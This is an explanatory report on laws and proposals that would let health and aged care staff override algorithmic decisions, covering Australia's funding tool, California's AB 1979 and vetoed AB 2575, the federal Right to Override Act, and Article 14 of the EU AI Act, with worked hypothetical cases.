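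The argument for consistency is serious, and critics who describe the dispute as humans against computers tend to overlook it. But a locked result is only as consistent as the answers assessors enter. The algorithm can give Mrs Novak two different levels if one assessor sees her in the morning and another sees her in the evening. The department's weak checks on assessors make this problem worse. They also give the government a reason to hesitate over allowing overrides, which would give more power to people whose qualifications it hadn't verified. Ruston's bill addresses that in principle by limiting the power to qualified assessors, but someone would still have to verify their qualifications.

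An algorithm can also be consistently wrong. The experts' article in the Hindustan Times argues that developers should ideally assess many people, provide care and see which level of support leads to good results. No public evidence shows that this was done for the Australian tool. Instead, experts estimated people's support needs from their assessment answers. The article warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and that it may underestimate needs related to memory, safety and complex care. The limited data on memory tests in the 2023 trial make this plausible but don't prove it.

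The article also argues that the errors in the 11 tests compound when the algorithm combines them. They could, but errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel out, and assessors who weigh the same tests themselves face the same problem. The stronger reason to allow overrides is that assessors know things the form doesn't cover. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

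If the algorithm underestimates dementia, correcting the algorithm would help everyone with dementia, while overrides would help only those whose assessor noticed and acted. Overrides suit unusual cases better, such as a rare disease or a combination of problems that few people in the trial data had. Frequent overrides could also help the department decide which rules to examine first, as they can with medication warnings.

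The cost of giving assessors the power to override the algorithm would depend on how often they used it. Suppose they raised 5% of 200,000 assessments a year by one level, at an average of A$12,000 each. That would add A$120 million in the first year, or less than 0.3% of an aged care budget that the government puts at A$44 billion. If they raised 30%, it would add A$720 million, and the annual cost would grow as people stayed on the higher levels. The government can't know in advance which rate is closer.

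The department could test this with a limited trial, once the law allowed one. The software already asks for a reason, and a delegate already has to approve each decision. The department could publish override rates for each assessment organisation and have independent clinicians check a random sample of cases, including those where the assessor accepted the algorithm's level. The rates would quickly show if an organisation raised almost everyone's funding or if its assessors never disagreed with the software.

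## Laws on the right to override: California, the US Congress and the European Union

Australia's override bill would lift a legal ban on changing an algorithm's result. Staff in nursing homes and hospitals seldom face such a ban. More often, their employer expects them to follow the software. Lawmakers in California, the US Congress and the European Union have written rules relevant to this problem.

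Debates about a "right to override" tend to mix up three legal questions: whether professionals must stay free to use their own judgement when software advises them, whether an employer may punish someone for overriding it, and who is liable when an output is wrong and nobody overrides it. California's new law answers one of these and leaves the other two open.

This section applies each text to an invented case. Ms Tran is a care worker who is certified as a nursing assistant, the usual qualification for her job in US nursing homes, but she has no professional licence. On a night shift in a nursing home, the software alerts her to turn Mr Hale, who hasn't moved for two hours. He cries out when she touches his hip, so she leaves him as he is and fetches the nurse. The next day her manager gives her a written warning for ignoring the alert.

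| Text | Must staff be free to use their judgement? | May an employer punish an override? | Who is liable if nobody overrides a wrong output? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979, California | Yes, if they are licensed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Law from 1 January 2027 |
| AB 2575, California | Yes, as state policy | Not if the override is the only reason | Makers and deployers of the software couldn't escape liability by blaming staff | Vetoed |
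| Right to Override Act, US Congress | Yes, if they are licensed, registered or certified | No | Not addressed | Proposed |
| AI Act, European Union | Yes, if they oversee a high-risk system | Not addressed directly | A separate law on defective products applies | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. From January, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still use independent professional judgement whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) defines such a system as AI whose output "aids clinical decisionmaking related to timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment". A sepsis warning clearly fits, and a falls score probably does. Medication warnings that run on fixed rules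 may not, because California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

The law does not cover documentation that involves no professional judgement. Software that only transcribes what a nurse said is therefore exempt, but a drafting tool that suggests a diagnosis may not be.

Earlier drafts were much stricter. One would have banned AI from any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement, which could have ruled out most of the hospital warnings that nurses now screen. Another would have required that no clinical decision be based solely on a system's output. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that the definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). Legislators settled on "reasonable steps". The California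 Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the amended bill. The Medical Board of California, which licenses doctors, was also neutral, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

The compromise left the law vague. It doesn't explicitly require a written override policy, any training or a doctor whom staff can reach at night, though a home could reasonably be expected to have all three. Enforcement is also weak. Doctors who break the law answer to the medical boards, and a licensing board can seek a court order if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The section sets no fine for nursing homes and gives nurses no new way to complain about a home.

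The law should still help some nurses. The California cancer nurse who followed a sepsis protocol against her own judgement would have a stronger argument from January, because a hospital that disciplines nurses for departing from an alert would struggle to claim that it preserves their judgement. But she would have to bring her case under a different law.

Ms Tran gets much less protection. Her nursing home is a health facility under California law (an assisted living home, which the state licenses separately, is not). But the duty protects only people licensed or certified under the part of the state code that covers nurses, doctors and therapists. California certifies nursing assistants under a different code, so her certificate doesn't qualify her for that protection.

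Another provision bars facilities from using AI to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct" unlicensed staff in clinical work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. For example, the home couldn't use software to guide Ms Tran through a nursing assessment. Turning a resident is ordinary care work, so the provision doesn't help her with this alert. But the right to override covers the nurse she fetched, who can decide that Mr Hale should stay where he is.

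### The bill that Newsom vetoed

AB 2575 dealt with the two questions that AB 1979 leaves open. The Assembly passed it by 51 to 16 in a final vote on 31 August, but Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker who provides direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," an output. A nurse who followed the software in good faith would therefore have had the same protection as one who rejected it. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, and the commissioner could have ordered temporary relief, cited the employer or sued.

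Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures. The drafters anticipated that an employer could write "always follow the alert" into those procedures, so a policy requiring staff to accept or defer to an output would not have counted.

The bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, argued that staff get the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Carmen Comsti of the nurses' union adds that nurses have a duty to speak up for their patients, and that they can't double-check a tool when they don't know what information it uses. The union also wanted to hold the companies that build and deploy the software responsible for harm, according to California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026). Ortega based the bill on what health workers had told her, which is good evidence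 that they fear punishment but weaker evidence of how often employers punish anyone.

Hospitals, doctors' groups and health plans opposed the bill. Their joint letter, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), argued that the bill would give workers unrestrained authority to override software without review, and that employers could face liability for responding to a clinician's mistake with peer review or discipline. Opponents also objected to the cost at a time of federal health cuts. The Labor Commissioner's office had estimated its own costs at $3 million to $7 million a year for an earlier, broader version of the bill.

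The worry about discipline is fair, because a hospital has to be able to act if a nurse clears every sepsis alert unread and a patient dies. But the bill's final text largely allowed for this. The nurse's failure to assess the patient would have been a separate reason for discipline, and the commissioner could have considered the employer's evidence of it. After the veto, the California Hospital Association still described the bill as protecting staff "even when a patient is harmed", which is accurate only in the sense that harm alone would not have proved misconduct.

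Legislators had already removed the part that would have helped care workers most. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows that the June version gave rights to any licensed professional "or other person" who used a system or saw its outputs, which would plainly have included Ms Tran. These people could have asked for a list of the facility's systems, with each one's intended use, its known risks and a summary of how it produced its results. Opponents complained that the required details assumed a modern AI model and made no sense for older software, which was probably true of the required summary of training data but not of the known risks.

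The final version of the bill might or might not have covered Ms Tran. It protected "a worker" without mentioning a licence, and Comsti said it would protect all health care workers. But the worker had to be using "professional judgment" within a "scope of practice", terms that usually describe licensed staff. Ms Tran could argue that her job requires the judgement to spot a painful hip and fetch a nurse. Her manager could reply that a nursing assistant has no scope of practice in the legal sense.

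### The governor's reasons

Newsom objected that the "solely" test was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He praised the bill's goals and urged the Legislature to return to the subject.

The first objection is sound, although the test would probably have hurt workers more than employers, because few dismissals have only one cause. If Ms Tran had also been late twice that month, her manager could cite the lateness, and she would struggle to prove that the alert was the sole reason for her warning. A future bill could change the test to whether the override contributed to the punishment.

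The second objection is weaker. The bill stated that the commissioner didn't have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. The commissioner would still have needed some idea of whether the employer's clinical explanation was genuine, but could have asked a nurse or doctor for advice. Labour officials already judge the honesty of employers' explanations in fields where they have no training.

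Unions had more success with other bills. Newsom signed laws that limit how employers can use AI against workers, as Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. From July 2027, one of them, SB 947, bars certain employers, including hospitals and other large health employers, from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone. If Ms Tran's employer is covered and a program that counts missed alerts had generated her warning, a manager would need other evidence to support it. But the law is about software that judges workers, so it does not protect a worker who disagrees with software about a resident.

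Ms Tran may have more protection for speaking up than for overriding the alert. An older California law forbids health facilities to retaliate against employees, licensed or not, who complain about the quality of care. She would therefore be wise to report in writing, before the manager raises the matter, that the alert was wrong for Mr Hale.

### When nobody overrides a wrong output

Suppose Mrs Lindqvist, who broke her hip after staff relied on a faulty falls score, lives in California and sues the software company. The company might argue that any competent nurse would have overridden the score, and that the staff's failure to do so was a "superseding cause", a later event so significant that it breaks the causal link between the software and the injury.

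The argument could free the company from all liability. If a jury valued her pain and suffering at $200,000 and put 60% of the blame on the company, the company would owe $120,000, because California divides these damages in proportion to blame. If the court accepted that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause, the company would owe nothing.

AB 2575 would have barred that defence to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, including the nursing home and the vendor. Both could still have argued that someone else was partly at fault, or shown that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as warning clearly about the system's limits. The bar would not have applied to malpractice suits against licensed clinicians. The bill would therefore have moved some of the cost back to the companies, but the nurse's mistake would still have mattered.

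California already prohibits a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, a software company can still try to blame the nurse. That defense may fail, because courts are usually reluctant to treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if it was foreseeable, and automation bias is well enough known that a company should expect some staff to trust a reassuring score. But each injured resident would have to defeat that defense in court, whereas the bill would have ruled it out for all of them.

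### The Right to Override Act

Senator Ed Markey's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), is broader than either California bill in most respects. It covers software based on clinical guidelines as well as machine learning, so it would include fixed-rule medication warnings. It defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output.

Employers that use such software would need a policy that lets health care professionals override it in time for the override to be useful. The professional would have to judge, at the time, that the override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would have to tell staff about the software and their right to override it, and train them in how to use it, when and how to override it, how developers built it and where it may be biased. They would also need a committee that meets every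 quarter and has at least as many non-managers as managers, including members of any union. This would be a lot of work for a 40-bed home, even if its quality committee took on the new committee's role.

The bill would bar employers from responding to a proper override with measures such as dismissal, discipline, a worse schedule, a denied promotion or a poor performance review. The main test is the worker's own judgement at the time. This would protect nurses from being judged in hindsight, but it could also protect a careless nurse who sincerely believed she was right. The California opponents' complaint about unrestrained authority applies more to this bill than to the California bill they defeated.

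The bill also covers people who decide on insurance coverage, such as the care coordinators who work with nH Predict. A nurse in that job could approve six more days for Mr Alvarez, and her employer couldn't penalise her for it. The bill would make naviHealth's reported 1% target very hard to defend.

The bill's weakest part is its rule on "override data", meaning any record of who followed or departed from an output. The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing this data about a particular professional, or about a group small enough to identify its members. This is presumably meant to stop managers from ranking nurses by how often they disagree with the software. But a home may have only one nurse at night, so almost any record of a night-time override would identify her. The exceptions cover explanations to the patient and legal cases, but not telling the next shift or the vendor.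 The bill does let employers review how well the software performs, and a home could remove names before sending records to a vendor. Lawmakers should still add a clear exception for handovers and safety investigations.

Two federal departments would enforce the bill. The health department would handle complaints about policies, much as it does complaints about medical privacy. The labour department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for retaliation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue. A court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for each override that an employer punished and $10,000 to $100,000 for each case of retaliation against a whistleblower. It could also order the employer to reinstate a worker while the case continues.

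For complaints to the labour department, the bill uses the rules of proof from a law that protects airline whistleblowers. A worker has to show only that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. This would avoid the "solely" problem that troubled Newsom.

This bill would help Ms Tran most. Its definition of health care professionals covers anyone certified under state or federal law to provide health care services, which should include nursing assistants. An uncertified colleague wouldn't have the right to override, but the bill also bars retaliation against "any individual" the employer engages who seeks the employer's help with an AI-related concern. Anyone who fetched the nurse because an alert looked wrong, even a cleaner, would arguably be protected.

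None of this is law yet. Markey introduced the bill in 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. A separate Illinois proposal, HB 4804, is tied to nurses' licences, so it would offer little to someone in Ms Tran's position.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, stop the system safely, and decide in any particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

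AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to check the device before sale. In practice, this includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Other systems are high-risk because of what they are used for.

| Tool | Likely to be high-risk? | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis or deterioration warning, pain assessment app | Yes, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
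| Falls risk score | Probably, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Bed sensor that reports when someone gets up | Only if its maker gives it a medical purpose and an outside body must check it | 2 August 2028, if so |
| Medication warnings based only on rules that people wrote | No, because the Act doesn't treat them as AI | None |
| Note-drafting software | Usually not, unless it also suggests diagnoses or treatment | 2 August 2028, if so |
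| AI that a public authority uses to decide who gets care | Yes, because of its use | 2 December 2027 |

These dates follow the delay that took effect in July 2026. Many tools will still be exempt after the duty starts, because it will generally cover a system already on the market by then only if the maker significantly changes the design. A home that buys a falls tool in 2027 could use it for years without Article 14 applying. A home that wants an override function should ask for one in the contract.

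If a European version of Australia's funding algorithm counted as AI, it would be difficult to defend under Article 14, because nobody can reverse its result. The law requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a government might argue that a formal review is enough. A private insurer's estimate of how long a patient will stay is harder to classify, because the Act lists the pricing of health insurance as high-risk, but not decisions about when coverage ends.

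Article 14 gives Ms Tran the power to override only if the home that employs her chooses her as an overseer. If the home chose only the daytime manager, nobody in the building on the night shift would have clear authority to reject the alert. A home that took the requirement seriously would name an overseer on every shift and tell care workers who it is.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not stop an employer from punishing an override, though an overseer who expects a disciplinary warning for each one has little authority. The EU's whistleblower rules do protect staff of any grade who report a breach of the Act.

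On liability, the EU goes further than California's vetoed bill would have. A new directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If defective software, such as a tool that scores the risk of falls, injures a resident, its maker owes her full compensation even if a nurse also failed to catch the error. The resident must still prove that the software was defective and caused her injury. After paying her, the maker might try to recover part of the money from the home.
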